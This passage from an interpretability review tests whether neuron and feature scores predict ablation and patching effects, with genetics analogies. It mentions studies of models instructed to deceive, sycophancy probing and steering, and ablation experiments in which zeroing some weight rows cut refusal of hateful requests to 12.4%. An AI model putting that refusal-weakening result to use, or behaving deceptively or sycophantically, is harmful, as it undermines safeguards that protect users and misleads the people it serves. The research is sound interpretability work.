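The researchers then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap narrowed when they chose the features using one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing features on both lists then flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing those that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

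Comparing sets of 16 features gives a more surprising result:

| How the 16 features were selected | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's output, including activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The features that the model's output is most sensitive to did no better than those most aligned with the probe. Both rankings leave out how active a feature is. Removing a feature changes M by roughly its activation times the gradient, so removing one that is inactive on these prompts has no effect, however large its gradient.

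For the selection in the first row, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a small set of features whose contributions (alignment times activation) together reproduce the probe's output. Although they used no information about what the model would answer, these 16 features had almost the same effect as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%. Here a selection based purely on the signal did better than one based on gradients.

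It worked because the probe's direction happens to affect the answer. In the bracket models described earlier, removing the directions the probes found did almost nothing, so the features that make up those directions would not have helped either.

In a set of 800 statements, removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way. The model didn't become more honest, since its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features apparently push the model towards saying "True", whether or not a statement is true. Both rankings ignore the sign of a feature's effect, so they can select features that push in opposite directions. Removing 96 features on both lists flipped 31% of answers, the highest share, but removing 126 flipped only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the model the other way.

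### Selecting features for steering

The input and output scores of Arad and colleagues peak in different parts of the network, and few features score high on both. Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test with later layers only, to check whether filtering by output score helps merely because it selects features in later layers. They counted how many words from the feature's own list appear in a 20-token continuation. Filtering raised this count from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size made no real difference.

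This measure favours the output score because both count words from the same list. The gains on AxBench, where another language model judges the text, are smaller but more convincing.

*AxBench* (2025) also includes a nearly direct test of AUROC. Its standard method steers with the feature whose published description was the source of the concept. A variant steers with the feature that has the highest AUROC on labelled examples of the concept. The two methods steered about equally well. The variant scored 0.186 in layer 20 and 0.143 in layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for the standard method. Published descriptions of this kind usually summarise the texts that activate a feature, so both methods select features by what activates them.

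Selection by signal worked much better for word meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked for neurons in GPT-2 that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word, such as "bank" as a financial institution. It reports that the model favoured words suited to the correct sense 73% of the time. Ablating the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating neurons that don't distinguish the senses lowered it by less than 1. If guessing would give 50%, the selective neurons accounted for about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Ablating the neurons for the financial sense of "bank" made sentences about finance harder for the model to predict, but didn't change how well it predicted sentences about rivers.

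This comparison is unusually useful because it includes neurons with low scores as well as high ones. Using word senses may also make agreement between the two rankings more likely. A neuron that responds to the financial sense helps the model only if it promotes words such as "loan" and "account", so training strongly favours linking the signal to the effect.

### A stable ranking with poor causal results

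A ranking that hardly changes from one sample of texts to another may still be a poor guide to causal effects. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row computes one number in the output of a linear step in an attention or MLP layer, so a row is similar to a unit but not identical to one.

In their first test, they zeroed the 30% of rows that each ranking placed lowest. If a ranking is good, these rows are dispensable and the model still predicts text well. They also calculated each ranking from 8 texts and again from 128, and measured the correlation between the two. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

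| Ranking | Correlation between 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (weight size × activation) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| The last two combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The last three rankings use attribution. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, and layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the model's output score backwards through the layers. Both were less stable than mean activation but much better at identifying dispensable rows.

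Mean activation is the average size of a row's output on ordinary text. It doesn't compare texts that show a behaviour with texts that don't, so it isn't a discrimination score, and its failure isn't evidence against AUROC. The result does undermine using stability as evidence of a causal role, since a ranking can be very stable and still measure the wrong thing.

In the second test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make models refuse harmful requests by zeroing rows. They used attribution to find rows that promote compliance more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones. Before any change, Llama 3.1 8B refused 48.8% of hateful requests. Zeroing the rows chosen by attribution raised refusal of requests about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while refusal of the matched harmless requests was at most 8%. Zeroing the rows with the highest mean activation lowered refusal of hateful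 requests to 12.4%.

The choice of rows to zero clearly mattered. With the rows chosen by relevance propagation, refusal reached 81.4% on hate and 92.6% on crime. With the same number of random rows in each layer, it averaged 27.4% and 26.4%. But refusals also rose from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a harder test of harmless requests that look harmful, and accuracy on school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 percentage points.

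The comparison with mean activation was uneven because only the attribution methods used information about which requests were harmful. Ranking each row by how well its output separates harmful from harmless requests would have used the same information and tested a discrimination score directly.

### Disjoint sets that both work

The two attribution methods chose largely different rows, but zeroing either set made the models refuse. The overlap between their top 1% (rows in both lists divided by rows in either) was 3% to 6% in every model and for every type of request, compared with about 0.5% for random lists. Two lists of 100 rows with this overlap would share 6 to 11 rows.

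Redundancy would produce this result. Suppose that 10,000 rows promote compliance equally strongly and that zeroing any 1,000 of them is enough to cause refusals. If two methods each pick 1,000 of the 10,000 at random, they will share about 100, or 5% of the 1,900 distinct rows picked. Both methods will cause refusals and do better than a control that picks from all the rows in the model. Eswar and colleagues accordingly don't claim that either set is necessary or unique.

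A small overlap between a discrimination ranking and a causal ranking is therefore weak evidence against the discrimination ranking. Tiwari and colleagues found that their two lists of 100 features shared 12. That is 12 of 188 distinct features, or 6%, about the same overlap as between two attribution methods that both worked. Kadir and colleagues searched for important attention heads with two causal methods. One method selected 20 heads and the other at most ten, with only three to five in common, but removing either set did similar damage.

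Even without redundancy, the lists are unlikely to match closely. As shown earlier, a unit's effect is approximately d × σ_j × (w_j · g). Suppose these three factors vary independently across units, and their logarithms are normally distributed with the same spread. The correlation between the logarithm of d and the logarithm of the effect is then 1/√3, or 0.58, and the top 1% of units by d and the top 1% by effect would share about 17% of their members. Even an error-free discrimination score would therefore miss about five out of six of the most influential units, though it would find about 17 times as many as random selection.

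Redundancy can also distort the causal ranking. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used attribution on ten million prompts to find groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that tend to matter together. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. Removing six random neurons usually gave a value near 0.

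But removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a ranking by single ablations would place them all near the bottom. A discrimination ranking that put them at the top would then look wrong, even though the six together control the behaviour.

Components that rank high on more than one list may be the safest choice. In the truth experiment, features that ranked high on both lists were a safer choice than the top features on either list alone. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found the same for neurons associated with particular languages. Two activation-based methods selected different sets of neurons, and the neurons selected by both had the most language-specific effects.

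### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Components | Ranked by | Causal test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Units in image classifiers | Class selectivity | Loss after zeroing each unit | Rank correlation 0.095 and −0.428 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Units in image classifiers | Class selectivity | Largest fall in accuracy on one class | Good |
| Antverg and Belinkov | Coordinates of word vectors | Two classifiers; difference between averages | Zeroing; moving towards the other average | None when zeroing; top always beat bottom when moving |
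| Kadir and colleagues | Dimensions of attention heads | Information gain | Zeroing each dimension | Same top dimension in 1 of 5 models |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Features | Alignment with a truth probe | Gradients; removing sets | About 12% in common; 6.1% flipped, against 0.8% for random sets |
| Arad and colleagues | Features | Input score | Output score | Few features high on both |
| *AxBench* | Features | AUROC | Steering | No better than choosing by description |
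| *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* | Neurons in GPT-2 | Selectivity for a word sense | Ablating sets | 8 points lost, against less than 1 for unselective neurons |
| Eswar and colleagues | Rows of weight matrices | Mean activation (not a discrimination score) | Zeroing sets | Refusal fell; with attribution it rose |

The choice of causal test explains some of the variation in agreement. Agreement was poor when researchers zeroed single components and measured overall performance. It was better when they changed sets of components or measured the specific behaviour the score was about. The choice of score also matters, because several rankings in the table measure something other than how well a single component separates two kinds of text.

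### Unwanted behaviours

Only two of the nine studies in the table concern the kind of behaviour that worries developers. Tiwari and colleagues studied deceptive answers, though the models were instructed to deceive, and Eswar and colleagues studied whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither study ranked single MLP units by a discrimination score. Kadir and colleagues compared rankings of single dimensions, but the behaviour they studied was copying an address.

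More evidence on sycophancy and errors comes from attention heads, and it is mixed. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gave a model various sycophantic personas and recorded how each head's attention changed. The head whose attention changed most had no causal role. But *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering the heads from which a probe could best detect sycophancy made sycophantic answers rarer. *COMPASS* (2026) tried the same approach for correct reasoning. Steering the heads that best signalled a correct answer helped little or not at all and sometimes made the model worse, so *COMPASS* instead selects heads whose output shifts the first token towards tokens that precede correct answers.

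Features selected for sycophancy have also worked for controlling it. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), setting the selected features to fixed values brought the sycophancy score to 0.33. This matched the best system prompt and was better than the 0.43 from steering along a single sycophancy direction.

Successful steering shows that steering a component can change the behaviour, but not that the component normally produces it. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) therefore also tests the effect of removing heads. It ranks heads by probe accuracy, takes the top 48 for hallucination and the top 24 for sycophancy, and keeps only those whose removal lowers the behaviour. The share of these heads that it keeps would directly measure how often a high score goes with an effect. Judging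 the whole ranking would also require the same share for heads with middling and low scores.

Nobody appears to have compared the two rankings for single MLP units and an unwanted behaviour. To do so, researchers would score every unit in a model by AUROC for, say, insults, then ablate individual units from all parts of the ranking on new prompts and measure the change in the model's preference for an insult. If AUROC is a good guide to causal effect, the average effect should rise steadily with the score. Because units can be redundant, researchers would also have to ablate sets of equal size from the same parts of the ranking, and compare the effects with those of ablating the top units by attribution and random units from the same layers. Testing 1,000 single units on 200 prompts would take 200,000 short runs, less than half the number needed to ablate every unit in Llama 3.1 8B one at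 a time on a single prompt.

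## How far can ablation and patching be trusted as the test?

Ablation can miss components that matter, so a high-scoring unit may contribute to a behaviour even if ablating it has no effect. Some forms of ablation also have large effects when applied to units that carry no information about the behaviour.

### Two units that can do the same job

Suppose units P and Q both promote an insult, and the model writes the insult if at least one of them is active. Let M be 1 if it writes the insult and 0 if it doesn't:

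| Units removed | M |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| P | 1 |
| Q | 1 |
| P and Q | 0 |

Removing both units eliminates the insult, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so an experiment that ablates one unit at a time would find that each has a causal effect of zero. Their attribution scores would also be zero, because M has levelled off. Copying either unit's activation into a run where neither is active would reveal its effect.

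If both units are active on every insult and on no clean text, each has an AUROC of 1, so the AUROC ranking is right about them and single ablation is wrong. But Q might be a dormant backup that becomes active only when P is missing. In ordinary runs its activation would be the same on toxic and clean text, so its AUROC would be 0.5 and neither method would find it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model, so no score based on those three measurements can distinguish them. Ablating units in pairs would reveal Q, but the 458,752 MLP units in Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs.

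### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known real case is in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this to a circuit of attention heads, in which three "name movers" copy the right name to the output. When the researchers knocked out all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Of the eight heads with the most influence after the knockout, four had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had done various other things.

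Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the preference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three name movers but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in those heads was sustaining the behaviour. Removing the name movers and the backups together reduced the preference by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

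Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone identified the eight backup heads with an AUROC of only 0.603, and the best attribution method reached 0.665. Gong and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.941 by ranking each head by how much its ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed. This method requires already knowing which heads are the name movers. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40.

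*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. After the researchers ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the model's preferred token.

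The effect is less consistent in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct next token's score with the fall in that score after ablation. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair amounts to 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the prediction improved after ablation.

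An effect may appear only when several components are removed together, even if none is a backup for another. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads whose removal produces a chosen language impairment. In 50 of 54 cases, producing the impairment required removing at least two heads. Some heads could have compensated for the loss of others, or each head could have contributed too little to produce the impairment alone.

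### Why later layers compensate

Some self-repair happens because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before converting it into token scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so whatever remains is scaled up. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest of the stream by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for roughly 30% of self-repair, but warn that the figure is only a rough guide.

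Other self-repair comes from components that normally counteract the one removed. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the last MLP layer, but which neurons compensated most varied by prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is of this kind. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers shifted these neurons in steps from their activation on one statement towards their activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Let λ be 1 at the normal activation, 0 halfway between the two and −1 at the opposite one.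 The contribution of a later component r to the verdict was then close to a straight line:

E_r = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ_r is the strength of the response. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. A backup that switched on only when the core failed would put a bend in the line, so a straight line suggests that the component was responding to the core all along.

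On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the name movers. Other recent measurements also suggest that components oppose each other before any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's output in ordinary runs in five of seven model families. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both processes in Pythia-410M. As ten heads were removed one by one, heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped doing so, while the net response of the backup heads grew.

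Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the core neurons because these neurons separated true from false statements most sharply. So in this task the best signals were also major causes. The task makes this overlap more likely, because a neuron that responds to truth only has to promote the word "true" to affect the answer.

Compensation by later layers doesn't make an ablation result wrong, because a unit's causal effect includes their response. If a head adds 1 and later layers make up 0.7 when it is ablated, its causal effect is 0.3. That figure doesn't measure what the head itself writes, and an effect of zero wouldn't prove that a head does nothing.

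### Gene knockouts

Geneticists have the same problem when they disable genes. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and under good laboratory conditions it can survive losing any one of roughly four fifths of them. But for hundreds of thousands of pairs of genes, losing both does more harm than the effects of losing each one separately would predict.

The method of removal also matters. In zebrafish, temporarily blocking the products of the gene egfl7 severely damages the blood vessels, but most fish with a mutation that disables the gene look healthy. In 2015, geneticists found that related genes had become more active in the mutants but not in the fish given the temporary block. Later work on other genes traced this kind of response to the breakdown of faulty RNA from the mutated gene. Mutations that stopped the gene from producing any RNA did not trigger the response, and animals with those mutations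 had more severe defects.

A fish has days to adjust the activity of its genes, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation. The model can compensate only through how its existing components react to the altered activations. But here too, the result depends on how the researcher removes the component.

### The replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do damage. Deletion removes the component's information about the text, and only this damage reflects the component's importance. Spoofing inserts false information. The model may then treat the text as if it were a different one, or the new value may conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training, which may cause later layers to produce nonsense.

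Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant that keeps the model's output as close as possible to its normal output, averaged over a set of prompts. No other replacement chosen without looking at the prompt can do less damage on average. This includes random replacements, because the damage from one is an average over the constants it might take, and the best constant does at most that much damage.

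Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the name task. As a reference they took activations from a matched prompt with different names, which should cause little spoofing because the rest of the sentence is the same:

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from this method (median) | Rank correlation with the matched-prompt result |
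|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from inserting zeros rather than from removing information. Zero ablation also gave the ranking least like the reference.

Optimal ablation needs a mix of prompts that produce toxic text and prompts that produce clean text. If every prompt produces toxic text, the constant that best preserves the model's output would keep it toxic. That constant might be the unit's usual activation on insults, and the unit would then seem to have no effect.

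The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use shows what can go wrong with zero. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on two matched statements, and D is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the current one, setting the neuron to v corresponds to

λ = 2(m − v) / D

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so the midpoint m is 3. On the true statement, D is −2 and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −3. This does much more than remove the signal, because it moves the activation well past its value on the false statement. On the false statement, D is 2 and zeroing gives λ = 3, which triples the neuron's signal that the statement is false. Setting the neuron to 3 gives λ = 0 in both cases and removes the distinction. With real data, a neuron's overall average will be near the midpoint for some pairs and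 far from it for others.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values for individual neurons, though these were randomly chosen neurons in attention layers and not MLP units. They also tried each neuron's most common activation, which they call peak ablation. With half the neurons replaced, the models' accuracy at predicting words or classifying images was as follows, in per cent:

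| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

Zero ablation did little more harm than mean ablation because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. Resampling did badly because the replacement activations came from inputs such as random characters, tokens or pixels. Activations from similar prompts would probably do less damage. No method was always the least harmful. For example, with 90% of the neurons replaced, RoBERTa kept an accuracy of 11.2% under zero ablation but only 6.4% under peak ablation.

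### Are causal sets of neurons unique?

Researchers often show that changing a selected group of neurons changes a model's answer, while changing random neurons does not. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much this result establishes. He studied four small models, setting neurons to zero, to their average, to their values on another prompt, or to their values on a chosen source prompt. He selected groups of 12 MLP neurons by their measured and estimated causal effects and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

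In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the preference by 24%. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

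But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, or with their average, changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relies on, with no sign that it removed anything about Paris. Zeroing random neurons didn't reveal this because they don't supply such a signal.

Suau and colleagues damped the units with high toxicity scores, which raises the same question. Multiplying a unit's activation by 0.5 halves how much it differs between toxic and clean text, but it also halves whatever the unit contributes to both. Feng and colleagues avoided this by fixing units at their average activation outside the suspicious sentences.

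The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz copied the neurons' activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba". In the table, an effect of 1 means that the model's preference for the right answer has disappeared:

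| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers switched by the 12 selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers switched by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest set that worked (median) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Switched answers for which two sets with no neuron in common each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Effect on the original question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
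| Effect of the same neurons on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Switching the answer rarely required all 12 neurons, and often either of two separate subsets was enough. The search covered only those 12, so it probably missed other sets that would have worked. In the refusal experiments, too, two largely different sets of rows each made models refuse.

Separate sets were common when the model favoured the right answer by a small margin and less common when the margin was large. That makes sense, because a small intervention is enough to change the answer when the margin is small. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

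The subsets that worked best on one wording of a question also worked best on other wordings (rank correlations of about 0.98). But the neurons had little effect on other questions. Even on the original questions, part of the effect was general disruption, since copying in activations from an unrelated question removed 85% to 92% of the preference. The experiments covered at most 11 questions per model and used one random group for each, so they show that these problems occur but not how common they are.

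### Attribution scores that miss large effects

Studies that rank every unit in a large model usually rely on attribution scores, which can miss effects that an exact experiment would find. *AtP* identifies two ways this happens, one of which involves attention. If a head gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change in its input hardly affects that attention, so the gradient is close to zero. Copying in a very different input might still move the attention elsewhere. The proposed correction recalculates the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps.

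The other involves effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises M by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 24%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the unit drops far down the ranking. AtP* therefore repeats the calculation, blocking the gradient through one layer at a time so that the two parts don't always cancel, and averages the absolute values of the results. This matters especially for units whose effects later components counteract.

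*When Attribution Patching Lies* checks how reliable each score is by estimating its leading error and dividing that by the score. If the result is near 1, the score could have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. The paper's correction reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. However, a better estimate of each unit's individual effect still misses P and Q, because neither has any effect when changed alone.

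### Patching a direction

Researchers also patch directions, such as the one a truth probe uses, by replacing only the part of an activation that lies along the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that this can create an effect through a pathway the model wasn't using.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 on toxic text and −1 on clean text but doesn't influence the output. The second influences the output but is 0 on all text. Patching the diagonal direction, which weights both coordinates equally, from a toxic run into a clean one changes the clean activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, a value it never takes in ordinary runs. The direction therefore separates toxic from clean text perfectly and passes the causal test, although neither coordinate does both. Patching the whole activation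 would reveal the problem in this example, because it would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would accept as correct. They attributed the cases found in practice to how the original experiments trained and tested the directions. The dispute is partly about what counts as a good explanation. The example's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how often real directions behave this way.

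Patching one MLP unit is less risky because the unit receives a value it really takes. A similar problem can still arise if two units always rise together and their outputs cancel, because changing only one of them produces an effect that never occurs in ordinary text.

### Locating a fact and editing it

A causal experiment may not show developers where to edit a model. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the words that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model can no longer output the tower's location. They then restore the original activations in one layer at a time to see which layers bring back the answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers with the strongest tracing effects were not reliably the best ones to edit when changing a fact.

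Tracing measures where restoring information brings back the answer. An edit only has to change the answer, and it can do that at any layer that passes information on to the output. So a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the layer that was edited.

The tracing result also depends on how researchers remove the subject. Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant in GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant.

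### When a score and an experiment disagree

Ablation and patching give good evidence that a set of units contributes to a behaviour if the replacement values come from matched prompts and the same intervention on random units has much less effect. Copying a set's activations into another run can show that the set is sufficient in that context. Neither method shows that the set is unique. If ablating a single unit changes nothing, this shows only that the model can do without that unit while the others remain.

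A developer who plans to damp only that unit can conclude from this that it won't help. But it is weak evidence about the effect of damping a whole list of high-scoring units, which may contain both P and Q. The null results for hallucination neurons are similarly ambiguous, because near-copies of those neurons may have stayed active.

Partial compensation by later layers is a weaker explanation for a small measured effect. In the earlier example, removing the toxic–clean difference in unit A lowered M by 0.02, compared with 0.30 for unit B. If later layers had made up for 70% of unit A's effect, the uncompensated effect would still be only about 0.07. Compensation of that size can change the ranking of units with similar effects, but only almost complete compensation can hide a major cause.

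The causal test may also mislead when a unit has a large effect but a low score. The neuron that mattered most for copying an address in Qwen3-8B had a lower AUROC than the average random neuron. Kadir and colleagues set each neuron to zero, which removes even a constant signal, and this neuron may supply a nearly constant one, as in Yavuz's first experiment. Replacing its activation with values from the other kind of prompt would help show whether it does.

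These objections don't explain every disagreement between what a feature signals and what it causes. Arad and colleagues amplified features on a neutral prompt, and the feature that responded to "primary" didn't make the model write about anything primary. Redundancy can't explain that failure, because no backup was already producing the word, and neither can a badly chosen ablation value, because the experiment removed nothing.

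## How can a study get from a high score to a demonstrated cause?

Geneticists have had to answer this question for thousands of associations. They narrow down the candidate causes, then change them directly in cells or animals. The best-studied example began with a signal in a gene called FTO, and geneticists still disagree about parts of the answer.

### From a signal in FTO to two distant genes

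The strongest association between common variants and obesity is in the FTO gene. The region contains 89 variants that are strongly correlated in Europeans and spread over about 47,000 DNA letters. None of them alters a protein, so they presumably change how active some gene is.

FTO seemed the likely cause, partly because changing its activity in mice changed their weight, but nobody had shown that the variants affect FTO. In 2014, geneticists examined how the DNA folds and found that the region containing the variants touches the start of another gene, IRX3, far along the chromosome. In human brain samples, the obesity variants were associated with the activity of IRX3 but not with that of FTO. Mice without IRX3 weighed 25% to 30% less, mainly because they had less fat.

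Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, then looked for the variant responsible. Their comparison of DNA activity maps from 127 cell types pointed to the precursors of fat cells. In precursor cells from people with the obesity-associated variants, IRX3 and a neighbouring gene, IRX5, were more active. The difference was absent in whole fat tissue, where precursors are a minority.

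Next they changed the activity of the two genes. Reducing it in cells from people with the risk versions raised heat production by a factor of 7, and increasing it in cells from other people lowered heat production by a factor of 8. Cells that produce less heat store more fat.

Claussnitzer and colleagues searched the 89 variants for one that disrupts a DNA pattern conserved across mammals. The best candidate, rs1421085, is perfectly correlated with the variant that had the strongest reported association, so no scan of those populations could have told their effects apart. They therefore used CRISPR, which edits DNA at a chosen position, to change rs1421085 alone. Changing this one letter from T to C doubled the activity of IRX3 and IRX5, and changing it back restored the original level. In cells from a person with the risk version, changing C to T raised heat production sevenfold. The edits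 left the other variants unchanged, so those variants cannot explain the effects.

Laber and Cox (2015), in *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans*, a commentary on the study, called this a convincing model for following up genome scans. They also asked whether other variants in the region matter, whether other tissues are involved and whether FTO plays a part after all.

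Later work suggests that the answer to at least the first two questions is yes. *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5* (Sobreira, Joslin and colleagues, 2021) tested 87 of the variants in mouse cell lines. Four changed the activity of nearby regulatory DNA in fat-cell precursors, and two of these also did so in nerve cells. People inherit all four together, and the risk version of each increases this activity. Deleting the region in mice lowered the activity of Irx3 and Irx5 in fat-cell precursors and in the embryonic brain, but not in mature fat cells or the adult brain. Mice without Irx3 also had a weaker preference for sugar. Some researchers had favoured an explanation based on fat cells and others one based on the brain. Marcelo Nóbrega, one of the study's leaders, said in UChicago Medicine's *Expression of obesity-associated genes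 correlate with metabolic and behavioral changes* that both groups were right.

That may overstate the evidence. In 2023, another group gave mice the C version of rs1421085, which is associated with obesity in people. The mice produced more heat in their brown fat and gained less fat on a rich diet, and the effect depended on Fto. Claussnitzer and colleagues had found the opposite effect in human cells, and it involved a different gene. Mice may differ from people here, since the effect was weaker when the animals were kept warm enough not to need the extra heat.

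The experiments leave little doubt that this letter affects gene activity in fat-cell precursors. Researchers are much less certain how much of the difference in people's weight it accounts for, and through which genes. Similarly, a unit's effect on the score of one insulting token may not carry over to the text the model writes.

### Testing many signals at once

Geneticists can now run such experiments on hundreds of variants at once. In a pooled CRISPR screen, they deliver many different edits to a large population of cells, so that most cells receive one or a few, and then compare the cells. Morris, Caragine and colleagues used this approach in *Discovery of target genes and pathways at GWAS loci* to link 124 genes to 91 regions associated with blood traits.

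Wünnemann, Fotsing Tadjo and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal CRISPR perturbations of GWAS loci associated with coronary artery disease*, targeted 1,998 variants in 83 regions associated with heart disease. They used cells from the lining of blood vessels and measured six properties, including nitric oxide production. Edits near 42 variants had a significant effect, at a threshold that allows about one in ten such findings to be false.

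That is only 2% of the variants, as expected for a screen like this. Most of the 1,998 were probably just correlated with a causal neighbour, and some causal ones must act in other cells or on properties that nobody measured. A variant that shows no effect in such a screen may therefore still be causal. Similarly, a unit may affect behaviour on other prompts even if ablating it changes nothing on the set tested. Both screens started from regions that a genome scan had already picked out, so neither could estimate how many causes the scan had missed.

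### Two association studies that rank genes differently

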